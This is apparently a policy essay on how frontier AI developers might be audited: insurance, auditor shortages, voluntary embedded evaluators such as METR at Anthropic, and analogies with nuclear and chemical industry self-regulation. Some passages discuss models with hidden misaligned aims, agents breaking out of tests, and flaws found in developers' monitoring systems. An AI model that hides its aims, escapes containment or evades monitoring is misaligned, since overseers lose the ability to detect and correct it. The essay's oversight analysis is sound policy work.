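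Weil suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. This would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The government could cover losses above a certain level, and courts could award extra damages after a near miss.

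He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is plausible for agents that break out of a test, since small break-ins will probably come before very large ones. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where the insurer may have no small claims to learn from before an enormous one. Compulsory insurance would therefore be useful alongside inspection, but it would be a poor replacement for it for the worst dangers.

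### Too few people to do the work

Licensed auditors, insurers and government agencies would all have to recruit from the same small group of experts. Khan writes that no meaningful pool of qualified third-party auditors for frontier AI exists yet, and that OpenAI's plan assumes one. Like Stein and colleagues, Khan sees private assessors as most useful when there are many audits to do. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to audit, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The Washington Examiner article argues for private verifiers, partly because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The lack of tests is a reason to fund research, but it also means nobody can yet say exactly what a licensed verifier should be able to do.

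Many potential auditors have ties to the AI companies. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people who had worked at the developers were well suited to evaluating models.

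Curi also reports criticism of evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of AI safety work. Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator, but a rule against them would be hard to write and easy to abuse. A better rule would require evaluators to disclose their funding and publish their reasoning, so that others can judge it.

Large consultancies could provide more staff, and firms such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients. But Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Evaluators who have spent years measuring models' usefulness may need considerable training before they can assess the dangers.

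Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage of auditors worse. Suppose 100 people can lead an audit of a frontier developer, and 70 of them recently worked for one of the five leading companies, 14 at each. If the law excludes anyone who has worked for any of the five, 30 people remain. If it excludes people only from auditing their own former employer, 86 remain for each audit. The looser rule seems better, provided that auditors sell any shares in AI developers, since a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI stock could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic. Barring auditors from working for the audited company for a year or two after the audit would exclude fewer experts than barring people who have already worked in the industry.

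Licensing more firms would not by itself create more experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both want public money to support new evaluators, and a levy on developers could pay for training as well as audits. If a law required deep audits of every high-risk system before there were more experts, most of those audits would be shallow.

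## Industry setting up inspection by itself

Companies can let inspectors in without waiting for a legislature to pass a law and an agency to issue licences, both of which must happen before licensed auditors can start. Trestman expects companies to do this voluntarily, to earn trust and head off heavier regulation. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let inspectors in.

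### The case for starting without a law

The best argument for this approach is speed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a proposal that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September, under which every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting access similar to its own staff's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to do this whatever its rivals did. A METR team had started work there by 15 October, and on 5 November, 54 days after the proposal, METR published a detailed assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. California's register of AI auditors, by contrast, may not be fully running until 2029.

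The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that outside evaluators such as METR also know the people they would be watching, understand the culture of a frontier developer, and can tell which remarks are jokes. Leicht expects that employees would post much less in an internal chat channel if government experts joined it. Outside evaluators don't belong to any of the departments competing to run American AI policy, so their skills would remain useful whichever department won. Leicht would also rather not have officials inside private companies every day if someone else can do the job.

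Private inspection can work across borders without a treaty, since a company can admit the same evaluator to its offices in San Francisco and London. But it covers only companies that agree to it. All four companies in METR's pilot in early 2026 were American. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports an expectation that China would be unlikely to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown.

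Voluntary inspection could also be a stopgap. Leicht would prefer a law but doubted that Congress would pass one in time. In the meantime, the White House could tell companies it wanted them to admit evaluators, and ask those evaluators to investigate when something went wrong. Industry could then agree on minimum standards, which Congress might later write into law.

Lawmakers would also have more evidence to work with by then. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Nobody outside the companies has a clear picture of what each one does about that risk or how well it works. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wants outsiders to produce this evidence first, much as scientists would, because nobody can write a good standard without it.

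Some companies that voluntarily admit evaluators may hope to persuade lawmakers that no law is needed, rather than prepare for one. Anthropic can answer this concern better than most, because it has also asked for compulsory audits.

### Incentives when outsiders bear the harm

Without a law, a reluctant company needs some other reason to stay in the scheme. Supporters usually point to pressure from customers, insurers and large buyers such as governments, and to the fear of a harsher law.

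Customers put little pressure on vendors to have their systems inspected when the harm falls on other people. Suppose that inspecting a hiring filter costs $20,000 and would save rejected applicants $200,000 in lost wages, but would save the vendor and the employer only $5,000. Neither the vendor nor the employer has a financial reason to order the inspection, even though it would save applicants ten times its cost. In general, if an inspection costs *c* and prevents harm worth *h*, of which a share *s* falls on the people who decide whether to inspect, they will pay for it only when *sh* is greater than *c*. A hospital that buys the medical planning tool has a larger *s*, because its patients can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Insurers, like customers, have little reason to prevent harm to other people unless it leads to a claim.

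Government purchasing works better in principle, because a public body can demand an inspection to protect people outside the contract. A city could refuse to buy any hiring filter that an outsider had not tested. But purchasing conditions don't affect vendors who sell only to private employers, or frontier models that are never sold. A government that badly needs a product may also waive the condition. And a scheme that depends on public contracts already relies on the state rather than on industry alone.

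Fear of a harsher law is the most promising of these incentives, because voters can be angry about harm to people who aren't customers of any AI developer. Leicht thinks developers would start granting access if the White House just said publicly what it wanted, because they would fear being compelled otherwise, and doubts that companies preparing to go public would risk suing the government.

Even so, each company has a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose a harsh law would cost each of five developers $100 million, and a joint inspection programme would cut the chance of that law from 30 to 10 per cent. The programme would save each developer an expected $20 million. If membership costs $10 million, all five gain by joining together. But if each company's membership accounts for only a fifth of the effect, joining saves that company only $4 million, so each company does better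 by staying out and relying on the others. With thousands of hiring-filter vendors, one vendor's membership would barely change the chance of a law, so a vendor would have almost no incentive to join.

Companies' incentive to set up inspection themselves also weakens as news coverage declines. A company that admits inspectors in the month after a scandal may see less reason to keep them two years later, when its managers have stopped worrying about Congress.

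### From occasional tests to embedded evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how leading developers used outsiders a year before the offers. Outsiders could provide extra staff, check a company's own work, or test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. To check a company's work, they could repeat its tests, ask whether the tests measured the right thing, or examine whether the results supported the conclusion. The Forum notes that repeating tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as results that change when someone slightly rewords a question.

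Nearly all of this was optional, and a developer could have followed the whole document without giving any outsider access. Developers would bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at whatever time and depth was most likely to be useful. The Forum described its members' practices instead of setting standards, and observed that few organisations could do the work.

The September offers went much further. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they would welcome evaluators with employee-level access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the institute that Miles Brundage founded, replied on 18 September with a letter of conditions. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They wanted:

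- the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's own assessors have
- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish the results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

The coalition's members were partly setting the terms of their own future work, but the terms are sensible. Access to the board may be the most underrated, because an evaluator who finds managers ignoring a danger needs to be able to tell someone above them.

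Anthropic has met some of the conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team its own equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the outside evaluator SecureBio, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. Anthropic pays Accenture, though a firm of that size could easily survive losing the income.

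OpenAI has made some progress too. In October, METR reported that a pilot exercise to stress-test the company's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Gyges's simplest objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this. By contrast, a bank cannot end its supervisors' access.

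Anthropic has already withdrawn a larger promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of the company's recent decisions. One was to drop from its safety policy a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Another was a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and listed real sacrifices it had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He has long held that a safety-minded company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices.

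That theory depends on the company staying at the frontier, so it gives Anthropic a reason to drop any practice that would make it fall behind. A writer posting as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark also says OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for a company in a race, but it also gives everyone else a good reason not to rely on the company's promises.

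Companies don't need a new law to make their promises harder to withdraw. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers. The contract could run for three years and require the company to give six months' notice and a public explanation before ending it early. In California, a large developer could also write embedded evaluation into the safety framework that SB 53 already requires it to follow. It could later rewrite the framework, but it would have to disclose the change.

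### What METR learned about Anthropic's risks

Voluntary inspection is best judged by what it has produced. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company completed in August.

The October review covered the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument has several layers:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
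2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed, affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
3. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway, though Anthropic is less sure of this if a model has hidden aims that affect everything it does.

The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is hardly an outside opinion.

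Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before announcing its new terms, so it could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

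The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and relied much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The argument from limited abilities weakens with each more capable model, so even a correct review of this kind goes out of date quickly.

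The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This may be the most useful result of the exercise, because even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out.

The reviewers could not conclude with much confidence that the risk was low, because they doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there was one. A finding of low risk from such methods is weak evidence. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If the assessment finds low risk 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high, a finding of low risk reduces that chance only to about 14 per cent. If the assessment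 found low risk just 5 per cent of the time when the risk was high, the chance would fall to little more than 1 per cent. Reviewers who work only from a company's report also cannot know what the company left out of it.

METR had much more information for its November work, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic chooses that threshold, and it had updated the one for AI research since its previous risk report. A company that sets its own threshold, can change it and decides whether its models have crossed it needs someone outside the company to check that decision.

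The deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

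METR saw relatively little in October and could publish all of it. It saw far more in November, but readers had to take most of the best evidence on trust. The redactions may have been entirely justified, but honest experts could interpret the evidence differently, so outsiders lose a lot when they can't read it.

Gyges would not trust METR's judgement in any case. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and that $10 million of its recent funding came, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, from a grant-maker funded mainly by Anthropic investors. Gyges says an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to decline the job.

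These ties are a weakness, but METR's published work does not look like that of a captured evaluator, which would be unlikely to call its host's report far from adequate. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, and the redactions make it harder to tell whether the evidence or the friendships explain that. METR's small staff is a harder problem to solve. Gyges puts it at about 35 people, so sending six to each of five frontier developers would take nearly all of them.

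### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Other industries' attempts to police themselves show what can go wrong. The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using data from 1987 to 1996. Heavier polluters were more likely to belong, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped, though their study does not prove that joining made any company pollute more, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Companies assessed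 their own compliance, and the trade association running the programme had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes. A company with a bad reputation could therefore benefit from membership while doing little to meet the codes. The association later made outside certification a condition of membership.

The nuclear industry did better. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but it lets chief executives see how theirs compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Operators took this seriously partly because an accident at one plant could shut down all the others, a shared risk reflected in the title of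 Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

Even the nuclear institute needed the state's backing to get companies to act on its findings. Its peer inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the federal regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute then told the company's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the chief executive soon left.

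| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | The institute and staff from other operators | Evaluators whom the developer admits |
| Who takes part | Association members | Every American operator | Whoever is willing |
| Cost of a bad result | Almost none | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, and a regulator that can close the plant | Bad publicity |
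| What the public sees | General claims | Very little | Conclusions, with redactions |

The nuclear evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so an operator lost little by helping another run a safer plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and each developer's methods would be very valuable to the others.

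Secrecy is also a bigger problem for frontier AI than it was for nuclear power. The nuclear institute could be effective while hiding its grades from the public because a regulator backed it up and other executives saw the grades. Frontier developers face no comparable regulator in the US, so publicity has to be the main penalty for a bad result, and every important redaction weakens it.

### A standards body and the law against collusion

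A joint body could let the industry impose its own penalties. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing such a body even before Amodei's essay. One of the possible names Leicht mentions for it is "FINRA for AI". FINRA is the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees.

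Mark sets out one way to copy it. Every member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Safety staff from the companies would help write the audit rules, and industry money would let the body pay market salaries. The body could require every member to let experts attack a new model before release, so no company would be at a disadvantage for being careful.

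But FINRA works because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as the rules became inconvenient. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body either not to appear or to have little power, with its rules weakened by members who are sceptical about safety.

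Competition law is the other obstacle. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often accept joint safety standards, but not when companies use them against a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after members of one of its committees helped produce a letter casting doubt on the safety of a new boiler device. One of them was a vice-president of the dominant manufacturer, whose sales staff used the letter against the device's maker.

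An agreement to use the same test for biological dangers would probably be easy to defend. An agreement not to release models above a certain level of ability looks much more like a limit on output, which courts treat harshly. A rule that only the three richest companies could afford to follow might look like a way to exclude the rest. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. A court may well reject the claim, but the suit could still make company lawyers more cautious.

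The powers a voluntary body would need most are therefore the ones most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The body could publish advice and share test methods fairly safely, but collectively punishing a company that broke the rules, or excluding it from the market, would risk a lawsuit. Congress could solve this by creating the body or putting it under a regulator, but then industry would no longer be acting by itself.

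Separate inspections avoid most of the problem, because each evaluator deals with one company at a time and rivals don't have to agree on anything. Cotra notes that companies already learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and reports, since sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Most of those publications leave out the practical details a competitor would need to copy a good idea. Evaluators could spread good methods by publishing more of these details, without the companies having to meet.

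### Can industry-led audits be credible?

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led audits are harmful as well as unhelpful. Internal audits, they say, easily become safety-washing, in which a company only appears careful. They consider outside audits better, but only if the standards are credible. In their view, standards that the industry writes for itself are not credible and undermine other efforts. As an example of a developer getting too close to its examiners, they cite OpenAI's secret access to the questions, and many of the answers, in FrontierMath, a mathematics test made by the research group Epoch AI. They warn that having such answers can make a test invalid even if the company never trains on them.

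Manheim and colleagues also criticize conventional regulation, which they think tends to become static. ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways people could use it changed in less than a year, so a standard written at its launch would soon have been useless. They propose a permanent, independent audit standards board that keeps revising how auditors work. Auditors would examine how a company develops its models and how seriously its staff take safety, as well as the finished product. The public, governments, auditors and developers would all have a continuing say. The board would borrow from accounting, where outside auditors see a great deal and keep it confidential, and from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration publishes the results of its inspections.

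Mark answers the charge of industry capture by arguing that every system of regulation faces it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. A formal body, Mark argues, would at least work in public, with government and outsiders taking part. This argument is fair but incomplete, because a seat on the board gives a company a vote as well as influence.

Cotra's better reply is that evaluators should publish the evidence. If they explain what they saw and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement. However, publication depends on the company's permission, which Anthropic withheld in November for most of the best evidence.

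The precedents do not help the industry's case much. Olson calls Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its decisions about users' posts, "largely toothless". Gyges says societies have mostly reserved self-regulation for entertainment, such as age ratings for films and games, where government control would raise free speech questions. That is too sweeping, since the brokers and nuclear operators also regulated themselves, but both groups had a regulator above them.

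Manheim and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to companies that write the standards and choose the auditors, and much less to companies that only provide access and pay for the inspection. Without waiting for a law, a developer could sign a contract that lets a board it does not control choose the evaluator and make the final decision on redactions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR leaves both decisions with Anthropic.
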